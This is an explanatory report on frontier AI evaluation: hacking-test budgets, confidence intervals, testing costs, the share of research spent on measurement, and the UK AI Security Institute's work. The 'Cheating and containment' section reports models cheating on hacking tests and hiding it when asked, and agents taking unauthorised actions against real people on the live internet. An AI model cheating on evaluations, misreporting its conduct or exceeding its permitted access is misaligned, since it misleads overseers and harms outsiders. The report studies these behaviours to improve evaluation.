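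AISI thinks that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. A hacker usually knows whether an attack has worked, but a model giving medical advice gets no such signal. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the HealthBench result could also come from the scaffold or from the language model that graded the answers. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

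A model's score can also depend on how the evaluator divides the computing budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt solved 42% of the questions on average, while ten shorter attempts with the same total budget solved 61%, counting a question as solved if any of the ten answers was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same change added less than 3 points. The comparison did not include the hacking tests, so it doesn't show which approach would suit them better.

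Because so many choices affect the score, readers need to know which ones the evaluator made. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for these benchmarks and the hacking tests, including company announcements, leaderboards and papers. They found that 69% did not report a token budget, 56% did not report the number of attempts per task, and 93% did not report a cost limit. Reporting these numbers takes almost no effort, and without them readers can't tell whether a model scored low because it is weak or because the test's budget was too small.

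### The price of a reliable result

AISI reported that an attempt at a hacking task with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Suppose it tests 5 models on 78 tasks, with 10 attempts at each. That makes

78 × 10 × 5 = 3,900 runs

The computing costs $39,000 at the average price, and would cost $234,000 if every run cost $60. The real bill should be much closer to $39,000, because few attempts use the whole budget. Irregular's prices were similar, from under $1 for an easy task to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. So a government can afford the computing for a large hacking evaluation, but the cost could be a problem for a university group.

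The 3,900 runs still leave a lot of uncertainty about any one task. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the best estimate of its success rate is 30%, but the true rate could be quite different. The usual formula for a confidence interval works badly with so few attempts. Wilson's formula, a standard alternative, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.3, n = 10 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60%.

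GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from about 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with GPT-5.5's. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. The results show that both models can complete the range, which may be what matters most for security, but not that Mythos Preview is better at it.

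Narrowing the interval is expensive. Measuring a success rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 81 attempts. At AISI's limit of about $80 per attempt on the range, that would cost up to $6,500 for one model. Measuring it to within 5 points takes four times as many attempts and would cost up to $26,000.

Averages over the whole suite are more precise, though adding tasks improves them more than adding attempts, as in the program-repair example. With 78 tasks and 10 attempts at each, random variation between attempts adds at most 3.5 points of error either way to a model's average. If success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, the margin of error for estimating the model's success rate on hacking tasks in general is about 9 points. Halving that margin would take 312 tasks, which means writing 234 more.

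New tasks need human experts as well as computers. AISI timed people on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. People work at different speeds, so each task needs to be timed with more than one person, and each timing of a 12-hour task takes a specialist more than a working day. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the best models, and more computing would not fix this shortage.

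Irregular suggests another way to choose a budget, based on cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts at a hard task produce 1 success with a limit of $1 each, 20 with a limit of $5 and 25 with a limit of $20. If every attempt uses its full budget, the cost per success is $100, $25 and $80. Attempts almost never succeed when the limit is very low, and a very high limit wastes money on attempts that have already gone wrong.

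AISI recommends looking for the lowest point on this curve, which here is the $5 limit. That is the right figure for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal who wants to save money. It is less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, because in this example the $5 limit misses a fifth of the successes, and a hostile government might be willing to pay $80 for one of them.

### Ways to test more cheaply

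Older research suggests that language models can be tested for less. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, a Stanford set of benchmarks that could cost over $10,000 to run on one model. They used the results for 37 models to recalculate the ranking repeatedly from smaller samples of the questions. The ranking was almost the same with a tenth of the questions, and models still fell into the same small groups with one four-hundredth.

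This led to a faster version, Flash-HELM. It first tests a new model on a small sample of questions and stops if the model is clearly near the bottom of the ranking. It then tests stronger models on larger samples, because their exact positions matter more. For seven models not used in its design, Flash-HELM produced ranks close to those from the full HELM, with up to 200 times less computing.

Even the full HELM benchmark could not reliably identify the best model, and in one case removing a weaker model from the comparison made the top two swap places. Perlitz and colleagues also found that cutting whole datasets, a common way to save money, made the ranking much less reliable. The safe way to save money was to ask fewer questions in each dataset.

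Hacking tests offer much less room for such savings. HELM had about 65,000 questions at perhaps 15 cents each. Testing one model on AISI's suite would cost a similar total, about $7,800 in the example above, but would cover only 780 long attempts at 78 tasks. Few of those tasks are redundant, and only six are very long. HELM was also meant to rank models, and a ranking can stay the same even if every score is too low. An official who wants to know whether any model can break into a network needs an accurate success rate, especially for the strongest models, which Flash-HELM tests at nearly full cost.

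AISI has since developed a method that does not depend on ranking. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that updates its estimate of the success rate and its uncertainty during an evaluation, both for single tasks and for groups of tasks. It stops running attempts when the uncertainty is small enough or has stopped shrinking. Pilditch explains the statistics in *Knowing When to Stop*. If a model solves a task every time, a few attempts may be enough, and the evaluator can run more attempts on tasks where the results are mixed.

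On public benchmarks for mathematics, science and writing, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without noticeably changing the scores. If hacking tests allowed the same savings, the $39,000 evaluation would cost between about $1,200 and $17,000. The true saving would probably be smaller, because ten attempts per task is already fairly few. Any method that stops early can also miss rare successes. A model that breaks into a system once in 200 attempts may look harmless after the first 20. Optstop therefore requires more data before stopping when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

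The tool reduces the number of attempts but does not shorten each one, so tests still need large token budgets. To reduce those budgets, AISI is trying to predict the results of long attempts from shorter ones. It is also looking for what it calls minimum informative budgets, the point beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. Neither problem has a published solution yet. A reliable forecast would make testing much cheaper, but a wrong one would miss the late successes that made larger budgets necessary.

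### Cheating and containment

Cheating makes a model look better at hacking than it is, the opposite of the error caused by too small a budget. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating in its hacking tests had tried to cheat. AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

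AISI used a second language model to find these attempts in the record of each run. It probably missed some, so the true rates are likely higher. Asking the tested models was not a good alternative, because their answers did not reliably disclose the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Many of the models also gave no sign of the attempts in their written reasoning.

AISI therefore has people check the transcripts behind all its published capability results, and it believes no undetected cheating has raised those scores. If 10% of the 3,900 runs in the example needed a closer look and each took 15 minutes, a reviewer would spend almost 100 hours on them, or about two and a half working weeks. AISI says the extra checking delays its results and that cheating can ruin an evaluation completely. Companies often want answers within days, so time may be a bigger obstacle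 than the cost of computing.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a more serious problem that appeared later that month. AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, and in 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and its staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the first alert. In several cases, though, only the caution of the people involved prevented a worse result.

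To measure the models' full ability, AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Some tasks also had faulty instructions that made them look impossible to solve within the rules, and the agents had no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. These conditions make it hard to say how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The 10 runs were also not independent, since some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online. For these reasons, 10 out of 122 is not evidence of a general rate of 8%.

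The incident also led AISI to pause its riskiest hacking evaluations, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced only on 1 October that most work could resume. During the pause, several teams tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring during runs, and changed how they design tests, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The price of $10 per run doesn't include the delay or this work. Restricting internet access for security can also make the results less accurate, because real attackers have the internet, and a model tested without it may score lower than it would when used by an attacker.

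AISI widened its advice to the whole industry on 12 October. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has overtaken several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their models, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the guidance as a response to gaps in both training and evaluation. AISI hopes to work with developers on good practice that could later become the basis of formal technical standards. It does not want to make its advice compulsory.

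Testing during development would add to the cost, because evaluators would have to examine several versions of each model. AISI's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that this is worthwhile, because the first version it tested did not complete both cyber ranges and a later version did. At AISI's average price, four rounds of the 3,900-run evaluation would cost about $156,000 in computing, excluding the cost of checking transcripts.

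## What share of AI research goes to measurement

Nobody publishes the share of AI research that goes to measurement. The nearest evidence comes from company accounts and from counts of papers and staff. Most of these counts cover AI safety as a whole, which includes work other than measurement, such as training models to behave well, and usually leaves out benchmarks of general skill, such as SWE-bench.

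### Counting papers

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that sorts a large database of academic articles by subject. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research, which implies a total of about 1.5 million AI articles. Safety research grew by 315% over the period, and the average safety article had 33 citations, about twice the average for all AI articles.

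ETO defines safety broadly. Its prominent clusters of safety research include gender bias, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). A count focused on hacking or deception would include far fewer articles. But ETO also leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, and all unpublished company research.

ETO has newer figures for 2019 to 2024, listed by country and organisation. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the world total, so the total must be about

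11,829 / 0.21 ≈ 56,000

China's 6,772 articles, at a 12% share, imply almost the same total. That is nearly double the roughly 30,000 articles in the older data, but the two totals don't make a reliable trend. American authors had 40% of the older total, or about 12,000 articles. That is slightly more than in the later period, even though the newer data show American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO probably changed its data or its way of assigning countries. The 2% figure applies only to 2017–2022.

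In the newer list of companies, Microsoft has 326 safety articles, IBM 241 and Baidu, in tenth place, 76. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, although both publish a great deal about safety. They are probably missing because they often publish on their own websites, which a database of academic articles covers poorly.

A narrower count is more useful for recent years. In 2026, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified all 55,794 papers in the main programmes of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. These are the main conferences in machine learning. The categories were AI safety, truthfulness and reliability (including explainable AI), ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. AI safety accounted for 2,328 papers, or 4.2%.

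| Year | Share about safety | Papers about safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share grew about 25-fold, mostly after 2023. From 2019 to 2022 it averaged 0.7%, below ETO's 2% for a similar period. Much of that gap probably comes from the definitions, since fairness and explainable AI are separate categories in the conference count.

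The conference count has weaknesses too. An abstract may not show what a paper is about, and the line between safety and reliability is unclear. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It includes only nine papers on AI control, which is research on preventing harm from a model that its developer doesn't trust, but this is weak evidence of how much work on control exists.

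### How much of safety research is measurement

The same language model sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers. Tests for dangerous capabilities have 55, red-teaming has 286, and monitoring models for bad behaviour while they are in use has 53. The table shows a running total as each of these is added.

| What counts as measurement | Papers | Share of safety papers | Share of all papers |
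|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| With interpretability added | 712 | 30.6% | 1.3% |
| With red-teaming added | 998 | 42.9% | 1.8% |
| With monitoring added | 1,051 | 45.1% | 1.9% |

Some of these papers arguably don't count as measurement, since a red-teaming paper may present a new attack on a model without measuring how well any safeguard resists it. Some work in other subfields also qualifies, such as studies that test whether models deceive their users. About 2% is therefore a fair estimate of the share of AI research that goes to safety-related measurement, averaged over the whole period.

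General benchmarks could change this figure a lot. A paper that introduces a new mathematics test would normally fall under general capabilities, along with papers on how to make models better at mathematics. Suppose a fraction b of the 53,466 papers outside safety are mainly about benchmarks or testing methods. The share of measurement is then

(1,051 + 53,466b) / 55,794

Measurement makes up 6.7% of all papers if b is 5%, and 11.5% if b is 10%. Even if b is 2%, general benchmark papers would outnumber all safety measurement papers.

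Nobody has counted b for these conferences. The 445 benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues give a rough low estimate, although some came from other conferences. If all of them came from these conferences and none was already in the safety count, b would be 0.8% and the measurement share 2.7%. The true value is probably higher, because the review covered only tests of language models, while the conferences also publish tests of image recognition, robotics and much else. The count of main programmes also leaves out NeurIPS's separate track for datasets and benchmarks.

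Two people could put measurement at 2% and 10% of AI research without disagreeing about any paper, because they count different kinds of work as measurement. The lower figure is more relevant to the argument that too little work goes into checking whether AI is dangerous. A new mathematics benchmark helps people follow progress, but it does little to show whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

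The average also doesn't show how fast the field is changing. If 45% of safety papers in 2026 were about measurement, as in the period as a whole, measurement's share of AI research that year would be about 3.8%, excluding general benchmarks. The true figure could differ somewhat because the mix of safety research has changed. Until 2022 the largest subfield was adversarial robustness, which studies how well models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and tests for dangerous capabilities, which hardly existed in the early years, have become more common.

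### What the companies publish

Conference papers give a poor picture of the companies that build the most capable models. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examined what three of these companies publish themselves: 59 posts from OpenAI (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind (from 2023 on). A Google language model estimated, from the title alone, the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. Those more likely than not to be about safety counted as safety research.

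The safety share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. According to the essay, Anthropic's share may have fallen because the company published more about its products, rather than because it did less safety research. The essay also cautions against comparing shares between companies, because a blog post on a company's front page is very different from an entry in an index of papers.

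The counts are also small, with Anthropic's 86 posts averaging about 17 a year. If half of one year's posts were about safety, the sampling-error formula from the program-repair example would give a margin of about 24 percentage points either way. The share for any single year therefore means little, though a decline over several years can still be real.

Titles are a particularly poor guide to which research is about measurement. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to help judge the risk from autonomous models, but the title *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* doesn't mention risk. A classifier could easily count it as capability research.

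### Counting people

Around 620 people at 68 organisations worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 490 more worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Comparable estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The figures are full-time equivalents, based on web searches for safety organisations and guesses at staff numbers from their websites.

Each organisation on the technical list has one main category. The evaluation category has three organisations with a total of 100 people: the UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19). The interpretability category has ten organisations with 122 people, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. Together, these 222 people make up 36% of everyone on the technical list.

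This is close to the 31% of safety papers that were about interpretability or dangerous capabilities. However, evaluators are 45% of the measurement staff, while tests for dangerous capabilities are only 8% of those papers. Evaluators usually publish reports rather than conference papers and often can't release their test questions, so counting conference papers probably underestimates how much evaluation takes place.

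The staff count overcounts some groups and undercounts others. It lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It puts all of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, and lists only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, which looks low for companies of their size. More importantly, it mostly covers organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so a university researcher who spends half the week testing language models may not appear in it. Critics thought the count left out dozens of organisations, particularly research institutes in China.

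### Why the share of spending is hard to calculate

For money, the share has a simple definition:

measurement share = M / R

M is what an organisation, or the whole field, spends in a year on evaluations, benchmarks and interpretability tools, including staff and computing. R is everything it spends on research that year, and should leave out the cost of running models for customers, which can be billions of dollars for an AI company.

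Company accounts don't give either number directly. They usually group costs by type, such as salaries and computing, or by function, such as research and sales, and measurement costs are spread across these groups. The engineers who train a model also test it, often on the same chips, and use the results to decide what to do next, so someone would have to decide how much of their time counts as measurement. R is also hard to isolate, because a company may use the same computers for research during quiet hours and for customers during busy ones.

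Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing is the best recent source on R. Dina (2026) reports in *We must pay Google the difference* that the company had $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Operating expenses in the third quarter alone were $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), more than in all of 2025.

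Most of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The R&D share was at least $4.5 billion in six months, not including researchers' salaries. Anthropic's total R&D spending is therefore probably above $10 billion a year, even without the large increase in the third quarter.

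M can't be estimated from these figures because the line for compute and infrastructure combines safety tests with training runs and customers' requests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company's public benefit purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic must balance this purpose against its stockholders' interests, which is a much looser duty than spending a set amount on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic played down in the filing how much it was willing to pay for safety. His judgement is about how Anthropic presents itself to investors, and its actual spending could be higher or lower than the filing suggests.

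M could be small. The earlier hacking evaluation of 3,900 runs cost $39,000 in computing. A thousand evaluations of that size would cost $39 million, less than 1% of the $4.5 billion. A company could therefore test its models far more thoroughly than any government does and still have a small measurement share. If Anthropic's share is large, the money must be going mainly to staff, interpretability experiments or constant testing during training.

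The price of computing also affects the share. Nolan reports that Anthropic's costs jumped in the third quarter partly because it bought computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If a company uses the more expensive computing for training and the cheaper computing for tests, its measurement share falls even if it does the same amount of each. The third-quarter expenses also include $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, which are not research spending.

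Less is public about OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 costs as $34 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion. The figures come from audited accounts that OpenAI had not filed publicly, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. The $34 billion includes the cost of serving a huge number of ChatGPT users, so it is a much worse measure of R than Anthropic's research computing.

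As a rough estimate, if each of the 222 people in evaluation and interpretability cost $600,000 a year, together they would cost $133 million, or about 0.3% of the $46.7 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spent in 2025. The true share could be several times higher, because the estimate leaves out most company evaluators and all the computing they use, while the $46.7 billion includes a lot besides research. Even so, the specialist measurement organisations are very small compared with the companies whose models they study.

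### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to that date. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Part of the work would have been measurement, since the plans included automated interpretability and tests on models that the team had deliberately trained to misbehave.

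The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it had never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much the team received.

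Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have been less generous than it sounded. The 20% applied to a fixed amount of computing, while OpenAI's total was growing quickly. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. At that rate the total grows 27-fold in three years, and 20% of the original amount becomes 0.7% of the new total. (The real decline would be slower if the computing "secured" in 2023 included contracts for later delivery.)

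The promise would also have been hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI did not publish how much computing it had secured or which projects would count towards the 20%. Anyone who proposes a fixed share of the budget for safety, as Bengio and colleagues do, would first need to settle how large the budget is, which projects count, and whether the share applies to this year's budget or an earlier one.

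### Philanthropic money

Foundations pay for much of the safety research outside companies and governments, and most of them publish their grants. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Between 2017 and 2023 it gave about $307 million to AI safety, or 12% of its total grants.

In 2022, Open Philanthropy granted about $73 million for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million. The FTX Future Fund promised up to $32 million before the FTX cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that November. The total for the year was between $85 million and $117 million, with slight double counting because Open Philanthropy also supports the Long-Term Future Fund.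 In 2017, all AI safety spending was an estimated $9 million.

These totals cover research on risks from advanced AI and exclude most work on fairness or privacy. They also include theoretical research and the training of new researchers, so the amount for measurement is smaller. They are a poor guide to 2026, because the field and its funders have had three more years to grow.

Open Philanthropy also appears in the acknowledgements of 120 conference papers on safety, compared with 10 for the next most common philanthropic funder. But most of the growth in safety research has come from outside the known safety organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of these, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026. The count misses perhaps a tenth of the links, which is far too few to explain the change. Ordinary university budgets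 and research grants presumably pay for much of the rest, and totals for philanthropy don't include that money.

A 2023 estimate also put spending on safety research inside companies at about $32 million a year across Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture. The estimate multiplied the size of each safety team by the cost per employee. The range was $19–54 million, of which Anthropic accounted for $6–32 million. Anthropic reportedly spent $433 million on computing that year (You), so its safety team cost between about 1% and 7% as much as its computing. Few other ratios have actual figures for both quantities, but this one can't be read as a share of the research budget because the first figure is mostly salaries and the second is entirely computing.

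### Which claims about the ratio hold up

There is good evidence that safety is a small but fast-growing part of AI research, at least as measured by papers. More than nine in ten papers at the leading conferences in 2026 were still about something else, and only a very large classification error would change that. It is fairly safe to say that safety-related measurement made up about 2% of those conferences' papers between 2019 and 2026, and that the share is higher now.

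Any figure for general benchmarks, or for measurement's share of spending, is a guess until someone counts. Measurement is often assumed to have a smaller share of spending than of papers, because training a leading model costs far more than most studies of one. That is plausible for safety tests and interpretability. It could be wrong if measurement also includes the tests companies run throughout training, which may use a great deal of computing.

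It is also uncertain whether the financial gap is widening. Anthropic's computing bill has grown about fourfold a year, while the number of people at safety organisations grew by about 21% a year, which suggests that measurement is falling behind. But the headcount is much less complete for people inside AI companies, where spending on measurement could have grown fastest. The companies could settle the question by publishing how much computing and staff time they devote to testing for risks, separately from the tests they use to improve their products.

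## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the hacking tests that showed how much a score depends on the budget. It began as a taskforce, which the British government gave an initial £100 million in April 2023 to study the most advanced AI models. That November, around the time of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", Sunak says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

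The AI Security Institute describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It studies what AI systems can do and how they affect people, and it develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. It is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It isn't a regulator, so it can't approve or ban models or fine companies.

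In February 2025 the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". DSIT's *Performance report* attributes the change to AISI's focus on protecting the country against national security risks from AI. Ministers also said at the time that AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. AISI's programme is broader than its new name suggests, since it still studies how chatbots affect people's emotions and political views.

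### Money and staff

DSIT allocated £66 million to AISI for 2025–26, about 0.5% of its £13.9 billion for research and development. Actual spending may have been higher or lower. This budget is the best figure for that year because AISI's costs fall within DSIT's accounts, which do not list it among the department's main areas of spending.

DSIT (2026) says in its annual report for 2025–26 that AISI has grown to over 100 technical staff. The count of AI safety researchers described earlier included only 50 at AISI, so it probably missed about half of them. DSIT's plans for 2026–27 to 2029–30 include £240 million for AISI, an average of £60 million a year, which is 9% less than the 2025–26 allocation even before inflation.

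AISI will get an additional £120 million ($161 million) as part of a package of AI measures in the October 2026 budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The effect on AISI's yearly income depends on the period the money covers. If it covers the same four years as the £240 million, the average would rise to £90 million a year. If AISI had to spend it within two years, it would have about £120 million in each of those years and then drop back to £60 million. The second pattern would suit buying computers better than hiring permanent staff.

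AISI is well funded for a government testing body, but it has far less money than the companies whose models it tests. Its budget for 2025–26 was £66 million, or about $89 million at the October exchange rate. Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, or about $25 million a day, so AISI's annual budget would have covered less than four days of that spending.

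DSIT also spends more on developing and using AI than on testing it. It has committed up to £500 million to a unit that backs British AI firms, and £1 billion to expanding the computing power available to researchers. Some of that computing power may be used for safety research, so the gap may be a little smaller than these figures suggest.

AISI can easily afford the computing power for its current hacking tests. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported AISI's warning that the most informative evaluations may be expensive. But specialists are probably harder to get than computing power, because the government pays them less than AI companies do.

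### Testing before release

AISI is best known for testing models before release. Developers voluntarily give AISI access to a new model, and AISI reports what it finds so that they can fix weaknesses before launch. AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by 2026, although some tests took place after release. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model.

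AISI's tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to work without supervision, the skills a model would need to escape human control, safeguards, and effects on society. AISI tests knowledge and simple skills with sets of tasks that a computer can grade. Long-form tasks are harder to score because the model has to write a longer answer, such as a complete set of laboratory instructions. AISI also studies people who use AI, including through randomised trials on whether they become emotionally dependent on it.

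AISI's most visible test came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. This is good evidence that a government team can produce useful results at the pace of a product launch, but weaker evidence that the tests changed what Anthropic did, because the company had already decided to restrict the model.

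Ministers put more weight on fixing vulnerabilities. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before many people use the models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens. Fixing a flaw before launch is a clear benefit, but a count of flaws doesn't show how many remain or how many the developer's own staff would have caught.

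### Inspect and the other shared tools

AISI also builds software that other evaluators can use. Its main product is Inspect, a free framework for writing and running evaluations, which AISI released in May 2024. The evaluator writes or chooses three parts of an Inspect evaluation, and running the evaluation produces a fourth.

- The **dataset** is the list of test items. Each has an input, which is what the model receives, and usually a target, which is the right answer or a description of one. In the program-repair example, the inputs would be the 100 faulty programs with their fault descriptions.
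- The **solver** controls what happens between the question and the answer. The simplest one sends the input to the model and collects the reply. A more elaborate one gives the model a command line, lets it work for hundreds of turns, and stops it when it reaches the token budget. Most elicitation takes place here.
- The **scorer** judges the result. It may look for an exact match with the target, run the hidden checks on a repaired program, or ask a second language model for a grade. It then calculates the average and the standard error.
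- The **log** is the record of the run, with the settings, every message, every use of a tool, the number of tokens and the scores.

The separation lets an evaluator change one part and keep the rest. To compare two models, the evaluator runs the same dataset, solver and scorer on both. To find out whether a model failed because its tools were poor, the evaluator can write a better solver. If the scorer turns out to have a mistake, the evaluator can often regrade the old logs with a corrected one instead of running the models again.

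Two teams can use Inspect with different solvers and token limits, so sharing a framework does not by itself make their results comparable. Inspect logs these settings, but this helps readers only if the evaluator publishes them.

Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made evaluations. On 8 June 2026 it released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The questions are worded the way real users ask them, in five languages, in text and speech. On 18 June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook and opened up parts of the software behind its own tests, so that other teams would not have to build everything themselves.

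These tools cost AISI little compared with what other evaluators would spend to build their own. Nobody pays to use Inspect, so the market argument for public funding is stronger for it than for most benchmarks.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds outside research. In October 2024 it opened applications for £8.5 million in grants on "systemic" safety, which means protecting the institutions and services that AI affects as well as improving the models. A month later it offered bounties for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for better scaffolds. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

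Only part of this money goes to measurement. Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, is one of the Alignment Project's partners, so it supports research that AISI helps to choose. This is a milder conflict of interest than if Anthropic paid for the tests, but AISI would be more independent if the partners had no say over which projects win funding.

### What the tests found

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) brought together two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, and usually gives the best result any model had achieved by a given date.

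| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Just over 10% solved (early 2024) | 50% solved (2025) |
| Length of hacking task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved (mid-2025) |
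| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts (2022) | 60% above experts (2025) |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% solved (2023) | 60% solved (2025) |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete a hacking task meant for someone with more than ten years of experience. It estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months or faster. Its 2026 estimates of the doubling time were much shorter.

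The biology result needs some explanation, because the percentages are relative:

relative score = (model's score − experts' score) / experts' score

The experts, most of whom held PhDs, scored 38% on the biology questions. The best model's relative score of +60% therefore means it got about 61% right, 23 percentage points more than the experts.

AISI also tested what people could do with a model, because a model's knowledge doesn't show how much it would help with a dangerous project. It asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, an invented figure, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying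 by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%.

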